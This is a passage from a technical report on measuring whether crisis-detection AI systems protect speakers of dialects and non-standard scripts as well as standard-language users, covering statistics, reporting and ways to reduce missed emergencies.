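A tester who has both real and matched messages can learn more by comparing the results. A gap in both sets suggests that the language form causes misses and that real users encounter the problem. If the gap appears only in real messages, their content is a likely cause. If it appears only in matched messages, the artificial text may be unrealistic, or users may already be changing how they write to make themselves understood.

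A tester can also combine the two methods. A speaker can rewrite a real dialect message in the standard variety without changing the facts, and the tester can compare the system's responses to the two versions. This preserves the content that someone in danger chose to report.

### Consent and privacy

Messages from people in crisis are among the most sensitive data a service holds. Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations from users who had opted in, removed identifying details and obtained approval from a university ethics board. A service should ask for permission when a person is calm, either at sign-up or some time after the crisis, because someone whose baby will not wake can't think carefully about a research form. Help must never depend on whether the person agrees to share their data.

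Opting in can also distort the sample. People who lack secure immigration status or share a phone with a violent partner may be less willing to let strangers read their messages. Community organisations can explain the study and help recruit people, but researchers should still report how many users of each variety agreed.

Removing names may not be enough to hide someone's identity. In a town with a few hundred Nepali speakers, a neighbour could recognise the writer from a distinctive spelling and a mention of a sick newborn. Researchers can publish rewritten examples instead of the originals. They can also run the software where the data is kept. In the study of the Levantine Arabic helpline, the models ran inside the service, so the raw recordings never had to leave it.

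Children need further protection. Egal and Taskin note that detecting a child's disclosure requires software to inspect private conversations, which conflicts with the aims of privacy laws. They used invented disclosures and, for future test sets, recommend clinical oversight and restricted access so that abusers can't learn from them how to avoid detection.

The people who write and read the messages can also suffer. The contributors to *DistressBench* knew the subject in advance, could return a task without penalty and had access to support. These protections matter even more in a small language community, where an annotator may recognise a friend's story. Researchers who read recent messages also need a plan for responding when they find someone the system missed who may still be in danger.

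### How many messages from each variety

A sample that matches real use would contain very few emergencies in the less common varieties. Suppose 2% of a service's messages are in a particular dialect and 1% of messages report an emergency. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 200 messages in the dialect, but only about two of them would report emergencies. The tester should therefore collect enough emergencies in each variety to estimate its miss rate, even if the dialect is then greatly over-represented in the test.

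The overall miss rate also depends on how often each variety appears in real use. If the system misses 10% of emergencies in the standard variety and 40% in the dialect, and 2% of emergencies are in the dialect, it misses 10.6% overall. A report should give all three miss rates, because the overall rate would be almost the same if the system missed emergencies in the dialect no more often than in the standard variety.

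The weights should reflect each variety's share of emergency messages, which may differ from its share of ordinary ones. A woman who writes to a chatbot in standard English about recipes may switch to dialect when her child is ill. The share of romanised writing also varies widely between languages, so testers can't use a figure for Hindi to weight Marathi or Nepali.

A service's own records can also make a non-standard variety look rarer than it is, because speakers who found that the service did not understand them may have switched to the standard variety or stopped using the service. Testers could help correct this by surveying the communities the service is meant to reach about how people would write or speak in an emergency.

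## Calculating the difference in protection

A tester with emergency and harmless messages in each variety can summarise the results in a few figures. These measure different things, so a system may look fair on one and unfair on another.

### Recall, its difference and the ratio of misses

Let *D* be the number of people in danger in the test who use a given variety, and *T* the number of them whom the system recognises. Recall for that variety is

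*R* = *T* / *D*,

and the miss rate is *M* = 1 − *R*. With *R*ₛ and *M*ₛ for the standard variety, and *R*ᵥ and *M*ᵥ for the non-standard one, the two simplest comparisons are

recall difference = *R*ₛ − *R*ᵥ

miss-rate ratio = *M*ᵥ / *M*ₛ.

If recall is 90% in the standard variety and 60% in a dialect, the difference is 30 points and the ratio of miss rates is 4 (40% to 10%). If recall is 99% and 96%, the ratio is still 4, but the difference is only 3 points. The difference is more useful for estimating harm because it shows how many more people the system misses out of every hundred in danger. The ratio can reveal a serious inequality in a system that rarely misses anyone, but it is unstable when there are few misses. For example, if the system misses one person in the standard variety and three in the dialect, the ratio of 3 is based on a difference of only two people.

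The tester has to measure recall at the threshold the service uses. A chatbot may have no visible threshold, but its instructions can have the same effect as changing one. When Hua and colleagues told Gemini Flash Lite to be brief, safe and focused on action, the share of urgent cases it missed rose from 5.9% to 19.6%, and the share of other cases in which it wrongly recommended urgent care fell from 20.2% to 6.4%. A tester who left out a company's instructions could therefore get both error rates badly wrong.

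### Matched cases

Suppose the test contains *n* emergencies, each written in both the standard variety and a dialect. Let *b* be the number that the system protected in standard form but missed in dialect, and *c* the number for which the reverse happened. Then

net loss = (*b* − *c*) / *n*.

In a hypothetical test of 200 emergencies with *b* = 14 and *c* = 5, the net loss is (14 − 5)/200, or 4.5 percentage points. This equals the difference in recall between the two forms of the same cases, because emergencies with the same result in both forms cancel out.

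McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a result. It uses only the 19 emergencies whose outcome differed. If the form of the message made no difference, each would be as likely to favour the dialect as the standard variety. The exact version of the test gives a probability of 0.064 for a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5. The "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the split that occurred, gives 0.041. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends mid-*p* because the exact version is too cautious. Since the two results here fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 limit, a tester should choose a version before seeing the data.

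Leaving out *c* makes a system look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues counted the consultations whose severity their system underrated with added noise but not on the clean recording. With moderately loud talk in the background, these made up 3.3% of the total, which corresponds to *b* / *n*. This figure can't be negative, and it would be above zero even if noise corrected as many of these errors as it caused. Models can also give different answers to the same message, which adds to both *b* and *c*.

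Counting every changed answer, whatever its direction, is no better. In the triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues, a line saying that a child's home was safe changed 15 of the trained model's 352 ratings, and a line reporting safety concerns at home also changed 15. But the first line lowered the urgency in 12 of its 15 changes, while the second raised it in 13.

### Excess misses per 100,000 users

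A recall difference shows how unequal a system is, but not how many people this affects. Let *q* be the share of the dialect's users who are in danger. Then

excess misses per 100,000 users = 100,000 × *q* × (*M*ᵥ − *M*ₛ).

This is the number of additional people the system misses because its recall in the dialect is lower than in the standard variety.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150 of every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a system had recall of 90% in the standard variety and 60% in the dialect, it would miss 15 of these 150 users if they wrote in the standard variety and 60 if they wrote in the dialect. That is 45 excess misses a week for every 100,000 dialect users. The same page estimates that 0.05% of *messages* contain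 signs of suicidal thoughts. A tester who mistook this for the share of users would calculate 15 excess misses instead of 45.

The result depends heavily on what counts as danger. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 0.21% of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations as being about mental health when the definition required a real person explicitly seeking help, and 4.90% when any mention of the subject was enough. Most of these conversations are not crises, so neither figure is a suitable value for *q*. But two reasonable definitions gave results that differ 23-fold, so a report should state the value of *q* it assumed and its source.

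A service that estimates *q* with its own detector will also underestimate the problem, because the worse the detector is at reading the dialect, the fewer dialect users appear to need help. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 dialect users are in danger, but the detector has a recall of 60% in dialect and raises no false alarms. It finds 90 people, and if the service treats those 90 as everyone in danger, it will calculate 27 excess misses instead of 45.

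False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. If *f* is the share of users whom the detector flags and *F* is its false alarm rate, a corrected estimate is

*q* = (*f* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

This works only if the tester knows *R* and *F* for that variety. When danger is rare, even a small error in *F* can make the estimate badly wrong.

### Equality of opportunity

Equal recall is a well-known standard of fairness in machine learning. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define "equal opportunity" as

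P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1),

where *A* is a person's group, *Y* is the true outcome and *Ŷ* is the system's decision. In their lending example, *Y* = 1 means that a person would repay a loan, and *Ŷ* = 1 means that the person gets one. The rule requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. If *Y* = 1 means that a person is in danger and *Ŷ* = 1 that the system recognises it, the rule requires equal recall.

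Demographic parity is a different test, which compares the share of each group that a system refers. Suppose 2% of dialect speakers and 1% of other users are in danger, and a system refers 1% of each group. The referral rates are equal, but the system has missed at least half of the dialect speakers in danger.

Equal recall does not guarantee that a system works well, since a system that flags everyone, or no one, has the same recall in every variety. A developer can also equalise recall by lowering the threshold only for dialect. If the detector is poor at telling danger from ordinary talk in that dialect, its speakers then get many more false alarms, which recall does not measure.

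This problem is more serious for crisis systems than the lending example suggests. A bank bears much of the loss when it wrongly approves a loan, and Hardt and colleagues see shifting the burden of poor predictions to the decision-maker as an advantage of their approach. But when a crisis system wrongly sends the police, much of the harm falls on the person they visit. An evaluation therefore needs to include false alarms as well as recall for each variety.

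Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter standard, "equalized odds", which requires equal recall and equal false alarm rates. If a detector is worse at reading the dialect, a developer may be able to meet this standard only by making the system worse for everyone else. A crisis system could then have to deliberately ignore some people in danger who write in the standard variety. Developers can avoid this by reporting the differences in both recall and false alarm rates and improving the detector for the dialect.

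### Multiplying the steps

For a spoken message, the chance of usable help depends on all four steps from message to help. Let

- *t* be the chance that transcription preserves the important words,
- *r* the chance that the system recognises the danger, given a good transcript,
- *a* the chance that it acts, given that it has recognised the danger, and
- *u* the chance that the person can use the help, given that the system has acted.

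If every step must succeed, the chance of usable help is

*H* = *t* × *r* × *a* × *u*.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Standard variety | Dialect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important words transcribed (*t*) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 8 points |
| Danger recognised (*r*) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 7 points |
| Action taken (*a*) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 5 points |
| Help usable (*u*) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 8 points |
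| Usable help received (*H*) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 21 points |

The gap is at most 8 points at any step, but the chance of usable help differs by 21 points. Four teams could each test their own part of the system, find a modest gap and reasonably decide that other work is more urgent.

Repairing one step would not close the gap. If transcription became as good for dialect speakers as for everyone else, their chance of usable help would rise from 0.57 to 0.62, which leaves a gap of about 15 points. Both groups lose the most people at the decision to act, but that step adds least to the gap. A developer who wants to help as many people as possible might therefore start with a different step from one who wants to reduce the gap.

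Each probability has to be measured on cases that passed the previous steps. Multiplying a transcription rate from recordings by a recognition rate from separate typed messages can give the wrong result, because the callers who are transcribed correctly may also be the ones whose words the classifier classifies most accurately. In the crisis tests by Rein and colleagues, for example, models satisfied every recognition item in about 67% of conversations and every resource item in about 65% of those, which gives the 44% that met both standards.

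Published results also show varieties differing at only one step. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), a model's average severity scores were almost the same in six languages, from 7.7 to 8.0. But it recommended the emergency room in 9 of 30 runs each in English and Arabic and in none of 30 in Hindi or Japanese, a difference that a test of recognition alone would have missed.

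*MATRI*, the Indian pregnancy chatbot, had trouble at the last step because its safety check sent urgent questions to prewritten replies, which were at first only in English. Versions with the check were more cautious but matched the user's language less well than versions without it, which made their help harder to use for some of the people the check was meant to protect.

### Danger recognised from a bad transcript

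The product is based on the assumption that a bad transcript makes recognition impossible, which is too pessimistic. When Jiang and colleagues added the loudest office, cafeteria and traffic noise, about 21% of words were transcribed wrongly, but the system still gave more than 90% of consultations the same urgency rating as without the noise. Some of those ratings may have been wrong both times, but a faulty transcript does not always change the rating.

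To allow for this, let *r*₀ be the chance that the system recognises the danger even though the transcript has lost important words. The chance of recognition is then

*t* × *r* + (1 − *t*) × *r*₀.

If *r*₀ is 0.5 for both groups in the invented example, recognition rises from 0.93 to 0.94 in the standard variety and from 0.79 to 0.84 in dialect. The rise is larger in dialect because more of the transcripts are bad. If the last two steps stay the same, the chance of usable help becomes 0.78 for standard speakers and 0.61 for dialect speakers, and the gap shrinks from 21 points to 18.

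Dialect speakers gain less if the rest of the transcript is also harder for the model to interpret. With an *r*₀ of 0.2 for dialect and 0.5 for the standard variety, the gap is 20 points. The result from Jiang and colleagues can't be used to estimate *r*₀, since many of their transcription errors probably affected unimportant words. To estimate it, a tester would have to select the transcripts that lost important words and count how often the system still recognised the danger.

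The overall result needs no such correction if the tester counts how many people received usable help. The separate probabilities then show where the losses occurred.

### Why the largest gap is partly chance

Chance inflates the gap between the best-served and worst-served varieties, a natural figure to report when there are many varieties. Even if a system serves all of them equally well, some will get better results than others by luck, and the gap compares the luckiest with the unluckiest.

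Sabadin and colleagues simulated tests in which every variety had the same true error rate of 10%. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points.

| Varieties compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

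With ten varieties and 100 cases each, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is 9.2 points even if the model serves speakers of every variety equally well. The standard error of a 10% rate measured on 100 cases is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 points, and the highest and lowest of ten such estimates typically lie about 3.1 standard errors apart, which gives about the same gap. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, halving the expected gap requires four times as many cases.

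Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in all six measures of inequality between groups that they examined. For the variance between groups, they give the exact size of the bias:

expected observed variance = true variance + average of *σ*²,

where *σ* is the standard error of each group's result. Subtracting the average of *σ*² therefore removes the bias. This figure uses every variety instead of only the two extremes, but a gap in percentage points is easier for most readers to understand.

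### The permutation test

A permutation test shows how large a gap chance would produce in a particular dataset. Sabadin and colleagues recommend it in this form:

1. Calculate the observed gap between the best-served and worst-served varieties.
2. Pool all the results, hits and misses alike, and deal them out to the varieties at random, keeping the number of cases in each variety the same.
3. Calculate the gap again, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.

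The average gap across the shuffles is the gap to expect if the models served all groups equally well. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

If several messages come from one template or one writer, the tester should shuffle them as a block, because they are likely to succeed or fail together. With matched cases, the tester should shuffle within each emergency, so that every variety keeps one version of it.

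In their hate-speech tests, Sabadin and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3Guard model had a gap of 11.2 points between languages in false alarms. Chance could explain this gap, since the shuffles produced one of 11.6 points on average. The same model's gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a gap that large.

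The emergency-room results in six languages also look less dramatic after such a check. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 30 points. If the true rate were about 16% in every language, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 17 points on average, with 30 runs per language. A 30-point gap would still be unusual, so there is probably a real difference, but it may well be smaller than 30 points.

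### Why the usual margin of error fails

Many researchers would use a bootstrap to estimate the margin of error around the gap. This method repeatedly resamples the test results, with replacement, and recalculates the gap each time. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps forms a 95% confidence interval.

Resampling gives unreliable intervals for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues with ten varieties, the interval never included a true gap of zero, because the calculated gap can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval included it only 64% to 76% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Resampling also adds a second round of chance variation to results that already contain one, which pushes the recalculated gaps up further.

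Lum and colleagues solve this for the variance between groups by subtracting the chance variation twice, once for the original sample and once for the resampling. In simulations with 100 equally served groups, ordinary bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while the corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. On real census data, a model that predicted people's incomes seemed to have clearly different recall by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

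Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming there is enough data to estimate every rate very precisely. That may be reasonable for credit scores, but tests of crisis detection often include only a few dozen emergencies in each variety.

### How many cases a test needs

Sabadin and colleagues calculated how many cases a test needs to detect one variety with a higher error rate when the other varieties have an error rate of 10%. About 200 cases per variety give an 80% chance of detecting an error rate that is 10 points higher. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 800 cases per variety. These numbers are similar whether the test compares 5, 10 or 20 varieties.

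Only emergencies count toward these sample sizes when measuring miss rates, because a miss rate is the share of emergencies that a model misses. If 0.15% of users are in danger, a random sample would need about 133,000 users of each variety to include 200 who are in danger, and about 533,000 to include 800. A tester who also wants separate results for overdoses and chest pain needs the full 200 or 800 emergencies of each kind.

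Testing the same emergencies in both varieties can reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose a system misses 12% of emergencies only in dialect and 2% only in the standard variety, again a difference of 10 points. A McNemar test would then need about 110 matched emergencies for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reduction is smaller if results in the two varieties are less correlated.

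Finding no difference in a small test does not show that protection is equal. If a system misses 10 of 100 emergencies described in a dialect, the 95% Wilson interval for its true miss rate runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. The Wilson interval is a margin of error that stays reliable for small samples and rates near zero. Sabadin and colleagues recommend reporting this interval for each variety, and highlighting the worst-served variety's error rate as well as the gap between varieties.

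### Weights can change the ranking

People often want one number that combines misses and false alarms. A simple version is

combined gap = *w* × (gap in miss rates) + (1 − *w*) × (gap in false alarm rates),

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The gaps in this table come from Sabadin and colleagues, and the last two columns apply two possible weights to them.

| System | Gap in misses | Gap in false alarms | Combined, *w* = 0.5 | Combined, *w* = 0.8 |
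|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 45.7 | 52.7 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.6 | 11.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 |

If misses and false alarms count equally, the guard model looks fairer than the word list. The ranking reverses once misses count more than about 1.8 times as much as false alarms, and a reasonable person could choose a weight on either side of that.

The combined gap can also mislead, whatever the weight. The word list had a smaller gap in misses than the guard model, but few people would switch to it to make a service fairer. Its gap is smaller partly because it works poorly for everyone, missing at least 54% of implicit hate in every language and all of it in two.

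Weights affect which system looks safer overall, too. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, with the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases and wrongly recommended urgent care in 16.5% of the others. The medical model MedGemma 27B missed 27.5% but had a false alarm rate of only 4.1%. If *k* is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed emergency, the average harm per message is

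*q* × *k* × *M* + (1 − *q*) × *F*,

where *q* is now the share of messages that report an emergency. In the test, 19% of cases were urgent, and GPT-5.5 comes out ahead if *k* is more than about 3. In a service where only 1% of messages report an emergency, *k* would have to exceed about 69, because harmless messages, and therefore false alarms, are much more common.

Whether it is worth accepting 69 false alarms to catch one more emergency depends on more than the unnecessary doctor's visits. Hua and colleagues point out that crowding in emergency departments is associated with delays and worse outcomes, so false alarms can also harm other patients.

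Emergencies also differ in severity. A weighted miss rate accounts for this by giving each emergency a weight based on its severity, then dividing the total weight of the missed emergencies by the total weight of all of them. Suppose that, compared with the standard variety, system X misses 8 more life-threatening cases in dialect, and system Y misses 12 more that are urgent but not life-threatening. If all cases count equally, X looks fairer. If life-threatening cases count five times as much as the others, the weighted excess is 40 for X and 12 for Y, so Y looks fairer.

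A tester may also give partial credit when a system recognises a problem but underrates its severity, though this makes sense only if the lower rating still leads to some help. Zhang and colleagues found that some models ranked mental-health conversations by severity fairly consistently but assigned them the wrong levels.

No calculation can show which weights are right. Clinicians can judge how dangerous a missed case is, and speakers of the variety know more about how a false alarm affects a family. The tester should choose the weights with both groups before seeing the results, then publish the weights and the unweighted counts so that readers can try other weights.

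### A reporting template

The table shows what a report on an imaginary voice service could contain. The tester recorded the same 400 emergencies and 400 harmless counterparts in both a standard variety and a dialect. The results follow the four-step example above. Ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Item | Standard variety | Dialect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | Version, date, instructions and threshold in use | Same | – |
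| Emergencies recognised (recall) | 372 of 400: 93.0% (90.1–95.1) | 317 of 400: 79.3% (75.0–82.9) | 13.8 points lower; misses 3.0 times as frequent |
| False alarms | 12 of 400: 3.0% (1.7–5.2) | 20 of 400: 5.0% (3.3–7.6) | 2.0 points higher |
| Important words transcribed | 392 of 400 | 360 of 400 | 8 points lower |
| Danger recognised, given a good transcript | 372 of 392 | 317 of 360 | 7 points lower |
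| Action taken, given recognition | 316 of 372 | 254 of 317 | 5 points lower |
| Help usable, given action | 310 of 316 | 228 of 254 | 8 points lower |
| Usable help received | 310 of 400: 77.5% (73.2–81.3) | 228 of 400: 57.0% (52.1–61.8) | 20.5 points lower |
| Matched emergencies with usable help in one form only | 104 | 22 | Net loss 82 of 400; mid-*p* below 0.001 |
| Excess people without usable help | – | 31 per 100,000 users a week | Assumes 0.15% in danger; source stated |
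| If the test covers more varieties | Best-served, with interval | Worst-served, with interval | Observed gap, gap expected by chance, permutation *p*-value |
| Weights | None | None | If used: values, who chose them and when |

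## Ways to reduce missed cases and what they cost

A change can raise a system's overall score and still make it miss more emergencies, so developers need to measure recall and false alarms in every language variety again after each change.

### Rewriting the message in standard form

If a model misreads romanised Hindi, a developer can convert messages to Devanagari, Hindi's native script, before the model reads them. In tests by Khullar and colleagues, this closed most of the gap in overall scores between romanised and native-script messages. Translating messages into English raised Qwen3-80B's score on romanised messages from 70.5 to 77.1 but lowered its score on native-script messages from 78.2 to 75.1, presumably because the model could already read the native script and translation added errors.

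The researchers then made rewriting part of the triage task. They used a "script-aware" prompt to have the model rewrite each message in clean native script, reason about it step by step and then choose a label. The table shows the results for romanised messages, with weighted F1 as the overall score.

| Method | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, emergency recall | Qwen3-80B, overall | Qwen3-80B, emergency recall |
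|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 75.9 | 64.3% | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| Every message rewritten | 77.7 | 51.7% | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Only unclear messages rewritten | 82.5 | 69.3% | 76.4 | 71.5% |

Rewriting every message improved GPT-4o's overall score but raised the share of emergencies it missed from about a third to nearly half. In Kannada, its recall fell from 61.2% to 40.3%. Qwen3-80B's recall rose slightly overall but fell by six points in Punjabi.

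It is unclear which part of the prompt lowered recall. The step-by-step reasoning may have contributed, because GPT-4o's recall also fell on native-script messages, from 60.6% to 53.9%, although these needed less rewriting. But in a separate trial on 500 messages, reasoning without rewriting lowered its recall by only one point.

Rewriting worked better on a Lebanese crisis line. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* compared five language models after training each on Arabic transcripts and, separately, on English translations of the same calls. High-risk callers were those who had described a method, an intention or a plan. Four of the five models recognised more of these callers in English, and the fifth recognised the same number. A general Llama model found 10 of 18 in Arabic and 16 in English. The results may differ from GPT-4o's because these models were trained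 on the translations and could adapt to them. However, the researchers had excluded 29 of 438 transcripts because the translation was malformed or incomplete, and a working helpline can't discard those callers.

Converting a dialect into the standard variety also risks changing how a model classifies the text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) objects that such conversion erases the dialect. In its tests, six open models labelled the sentiment of tweets in African American English and of standard English versions. The labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs. The highest rates came from two models that often changed their label even between two dialect versions of the same tweet. For the other four, the range was 15% to 22%. The study does not show which label was right.

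A rewrite could turn "I be thinking about not waking up" into "I am thinking about not waking up", which loses the information that the thought keeps returning. A service can avoid this by checking both versions and acting if either one suggests danger. It would still catch every emergency it would have caught from the original alone, but it would also have the false alarms from both versions.

### Re-examining only the unclear messages

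The last row of the table shows what Khullar and colleagues call selective routing. The model first labels the user's original message. The system accepts the label if it is "emergency" or "non-emergency". If it is "insufficient information", the model labels the message again using the script-aware prompt.

Recall can't fall under this arrangement, because messages labelled as emergencies in the first pass skip the second. This explains why no language lost recall, but it doesn't show that the second pass is accurate. Labelling every unclear message an emergency would raise recall even more. GPT-4o's overall score also rose, from 75.9 to 82.5, which is better evidence because it suggests that many harmless messages were classified correctly in the second pass too. The study doesn't report a separate false alarm rate.

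The method's weakness is that it accepts the first-pass result whenever the model seems sure, so it never re-examines an emergency that the first pass labelled "non-emergency". Even with routing, GPT-4o missed 31% of romanised emergencies.

Routing uses fewer output tokens than rewriting every message, but the saving is smaller than the paper states. GPT-4o sent 24% of messages to the second pass and Qwen3-80B sent 16%. The paper's text reports that output fell by 76% for GPT-4o and 85% for Qwen3-80B, but its cost table shows reductions of 24% (from 329,000 to 249,000 tokens) and 52% (from 668,000 to 319,000). The larger figures appear to be the shares of messages that skipped the second pass.

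Another option is to remove the "insufficient information" label. For *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), annotators flagged missing details separately but still had to choose one of four levels of care, based on the safest reasonable reading of the inquiry. If two neighbouring levels were plausible, they chose the more urgent one. A service that followed this rule would give advice in every unclear emergency, but it would also send more people with vague, harmless complaints to a doctor.

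### Sending uncertain transcripts to a human

For speech, a service can use the recogniser's own uncertainty to decide when a person should listen. TRIDENT, the Caribbean dispatch design by Galbraith and colleagues, calculates

confidence = exp[(1/*N*) × Σ log P(*tᵢ* | *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁, audio)],

where *N* is the number of tokens in the transcript and P is the probability that the recogniser gave to each token it wrote. The result is the geometric mean of those probabilities. TRIDENT considers a transcript unreliable if its confidence is below 0.7.

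Average confidence can be high even when one word is doubtful. If nine tokens each have a probability of 0.95 and the word "not" has a probability of 0.2, the confidence is still 0.81.

TRIDENT combines this figure with two others. A language model scores how urgent the caller's words are, and audio software scores distress from pitch, loudness and unsteadiness in the voice. Together they decide who reaches a dispatcher first, and the dispatcher makes the medical decision. These are four of the design's rules:

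| Confidence in transcript | Urgent words found | Distress in voice | Place in queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes or no | High | Immediate |
| Low | Yes | Low | Elevated |
| Low | No | Low | Standard, with a note to check the audio |
| High | Yes | Low | Elevated |

Suppose two callers calmly report that a grandmother has collapsed. Galbraith and colleagues stress that calm people do report life-threatening emergencies. One caller speaks standard English, so the software finds the urgent words and a dispatcher answers within a minute or two. The other speaks Patois, and her transcript is too garbled to show any urgency, so she waits in the standard queue. Moving every low-confidence call up the queue would protect her, but it would take up dispatchers' time during a hurricane, when they have the least to spare.

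Nobody has validated TRIDENT on emergency calls, and its creators have not optimised its thresholds. The distress score may be its weakest part. In research TRIDENT's creators cite, software recognised emotions with 63% accuracy in a standard test but 45.6% in real emergency calls.

A recogniser can also give a wrong transcript a high confidence score, so no human checks the recording. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) describes such errors in noisy recordings. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), an older test, four of 16 transcripts contained a sentence nobody had said. Whisper added a remark about a beloved wife to one woman's account of her mother's death.

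In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) measured how well uncertainty locates speech recognition errors on recordings of English meetings and dinner parties. They set the cut-off so that 70% of flagged tokens were wrong. At that setting, the recogniser's own uncertainty flagged between 4% and 18.5% of the wrong tokens, depending on the recordings, and a detector they trained for the purpose flagged between 10% and 49%. TRIDENT scores whole statements, so these rates don't apply to it directly, but they are a reason for caution.

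Developers can make a recogniser's confidence scores match its accuracy more closely. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) tested a recogniser on speech from outside its usual domain. At worst, its confidence in a word differed from its actual accuracy by 47 percentage points. An additional module, trained on 20,000 recordings of such speech, reduced this to 12 points. The same approach might work for a dialect if a developer had enough recordings of it. Confidence also varies with the speaker's emotion, according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), so a threshold of 0.7 may not mean the same thing for a frightened caller as for a calm one.

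Even accurate confidence scores can leave groups unequal. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can widen gaps in accuracy. If confidence is low when the model misreads standard speech but high when it misreads dialect, human reviewers will mostly correct errors about standard speakers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a different pattern, in which confidence is most often low for under-represented groups, so their members get decisions from unaided humans while everyone else gets AI-assisted ones. This may be better for a caller who speaks Patois if a dispatcher is free and understands her.

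*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method for keeping both unfairness and the rate of abstention within chosen limits. An emergency service should choose these limits carefully, because if speakers of a dialect need a human more often, forcing their referral rate down to everyone else's would take help away from them.

### Training on the variety

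Further training, or fine-tuning, tries to fix the misunderstanding itself. The results depend heavily on what the model learns from.

Dorn and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with Latimer, a GPT-based model that its developers fine-tuned on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. Latimer's false alarms for anger were 2.6 times as frequent in dialect tweets as in other tweets, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o mini. But Latimer's average recall across emotions was slightly lower, at 0.67 against 0.70, and it recognised no more of the sadness than GPT-4o mini did. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them, though Dorn and colleagues see the smaller disparities as evidence that inclusive training makes models fairer. Such training also does little for a system meant to notice despair if the system still overlooks sadness.

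Training on actual crisis calls had a much larger effect at the Lebanese helpline. Before fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in Arabic recognised none of the 18 high-risk calls in the test. After training on 237 calls, it recognised 12 and raised 3 false alarms among 42 other calls. The Llama model, which was given English translations, recognised 11 high-risk calls before training and 16 after, with 6 false alarms each time.

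Training made the Arabic model better at telling high-risk calls from others, not just more likely to flag calls. The chance that it scored a high-risk call above one that was not high-risk rose from 59%, not much better than guessing, to 91%. However, the test was small, and the 95% interval for the model's recall runs from 44% to 84%. The helpline's operators supplied the labels, so a model trained on them also learns the operators' mistakes.

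In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, fine-tuning raised the share of tweets that got the same sentiment label in dialect and in standard English by at most 5 percentage points. Activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state in a direction associated with the dialect, raised it by 4 to 14 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the fine-tuning trained the models to continue text in the matching dialect, not to classify it. A higher share also does not necessarily mean more accurate labels, since two matching labels can both be wrong. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models do not have.

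Training can also weaken a model's protection for some speakers. The Bangla classifier that learned only from romanised prompts did badly on Bangla script, and training on triage cases made a small model less cautious with families who needed an interpreter. Developers should therefore retest every variety after fine-tuning, not just the one the training was meant to help.

### Lowering the threshold

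Lowering the threshold is quick and needs no new model, but it works well only if the detector already distinguishes signs of danger from ordinary talk in the dialect.

Suppose the scores of safe and dangerous messages each form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the standard variety, dangerous messages score 3 points higher on average than safe ones, and the service has set its threshold for 90% recall. The table compares two detectors that fail dialect speakers. One scores every dialect message 1 point too low. The other ranks dialect messages poorly, so dangerous ones score only 1 point higher on average than safe ones.

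| | Recall, shared threshold | False alarms, shared threshold | Recall, dialect threshold | False alarms, dialect threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard variety | 90% | 4% | – | – |
| Dialect, scores too low | 61% | 0.3% | 90% | 4% |
| Dialect, poor ranking | 24% | 4% | 90% | 61% |

A separate threshold fully fixes the first detector. With the second detector, the service can reach 90% recall only by flagging 61% of safe dialect speakers, which would be intolerable if a flag led to a police visit.

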